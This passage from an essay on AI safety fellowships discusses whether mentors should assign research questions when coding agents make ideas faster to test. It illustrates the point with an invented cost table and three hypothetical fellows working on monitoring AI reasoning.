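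Scores can also mislead people on narrower problems. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects, each of which produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. People who looked through the logs often came away with wrong impressions, and the metrics often failed to measure what the task was for. Someone still had to decide what was worth measuring, which is a large part of choosing a question.

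Agents make it much faster to test a question. Suppose they cut the time needed to check any idea to one day, spent mostly on reading and talking to people. The other numbers are the invented ones from the earlier estimate.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Days to check one of the fellow's ideas | 3 | 1 |
| Days to find one that survives | 9 | 3 |
| Days to find a mentor's project that survives | 3 | 1.5 |
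| Days saved by a ready-made question | 6 | 1.5 |
| Fellow's ideas that survive nine days of checking | 1 | 3 |

With agents, assigning a question saves the fellow a day and a half instead of six, so saving time is a much weaker reason to do it. But after nine days she has three workable ideas to choose from, instead of the one she would have had without agents. If the ideas' quality follows a bell curve, someone who can identify the better of two ideas about 60 percent of the time will pick one that is, on average, 0.26 standard deviations above the mean. Someone who can do so about 77 percent of the time will gain 0.63. The *TASTE* results suggest that AI models can't yet make this judgment for her.

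Making experiments easier to run also strengthens the case for menus in one way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. If other mentors have a similar backlog, a fellow with agents could test several of her mentor's ideas before choosing one, and might still find a better project among them than among her own ideas.

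If agents take over routine experiments, new researchers will need to make good research choices earlier, which is a reason to let them practice sooner. But they may need experience of routine work to notice when an agent has done it badly. Employers told MATS that senior engineers use AI coding tools far more effectively than junior ones, who often accept poor code without questioning it. A sensible compromise is for the fellow to work on the mentor's question as her main project and use agents to test her own ideas alongside it.

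No program or mentor seems to have said publicly that AI agents have changed how they assign projects. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Ryan Kidd of MATS, covers how coding agents are making engineering less of a barrier and changing which researchers employers want. The Anthropic stream's winter 2027 entry still gives fellows about a week to try out projects, as in summer 2026, though they can probably test more projects in that time now.

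### Three invented fellows

Suppose three people join a twelve-week program to work on whether developers can monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning.

The first fellow has built payment software for eight years, has never chosen a research question, and wants a job on a safety team. A project menu with a trial week would suit her best. Her mentor offers the hint study and two other projects on faithful reasoning. She has agents write a pilot for each and reads their code closely, which she can do better than most fellows. If she had to propose her own question, she would spend the first few weeks on reading and guesswork, where she has no advantage.

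The fellow chooses the hint study, and her mentor hands over decisions in stages, one of which gives her a few days to work on an idea of her own. The mentor can then tell an employer something about her judgment as well as her speed. If the mentor had only one project that needed an engineer, assigning it to her would probably work nearly as well.

The second fellow is finishing a PhD in statistics and has led two papers, so she would meet Perez's threshold. She suspects that hint studies exaggerate the problem because models sometimes change their answers by chance. If 90 of 300 answers change when she adds a hint, but 30 change when she asks again without the hint, the hint may have caused only about 60 of the changes. She should propose her own question within the mentor's agenda.

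Her record shows that she can finish a project, but not that she knows what matters in AI safety, and she may be drawn to problems that resemble her thesis. She should bring four or five ideas instead of one, and ask the mentor which have already been tried and who would act on the answers. They should agree on a question by the end of the second week, with one of the mentor's projects as a fallback. If she later wants to pursue her own agenda, she could apply to the Residency's Bridge track, which MATS also offers to recent PhDs as an alternative to a postdoc.

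The third fellow spent six years on the staff of a legislative committee and doesn't code. She knows the committee will soon draft rules on what AI companies must report, and her mentor knows how far anyone can trust a model's written reasoning. Through joint shaping, they arrive at a question neither would have written alone: what evidence should a company have to publish before it can count reading its model's reasoning as a safeguard?

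A fellow researching policy might base her own question on a technical misunderstanding, while her mentor might assign one that asks for something the relevant committee has no power to require. If she wants to do policy work rather than research, she might prefer a different program. In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI and partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute pitch the projects, so someone already wants the result. The employers MATS interviewed considered direct involvement in policymaking far more valuable than a policy project completed in isolation.

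She should find out the committee's timetable before she chooses a research question, whichever program she joins. If the committee finishes drafting in week eight, a four-page memo in week six will be more useful than a paper in week twelve.
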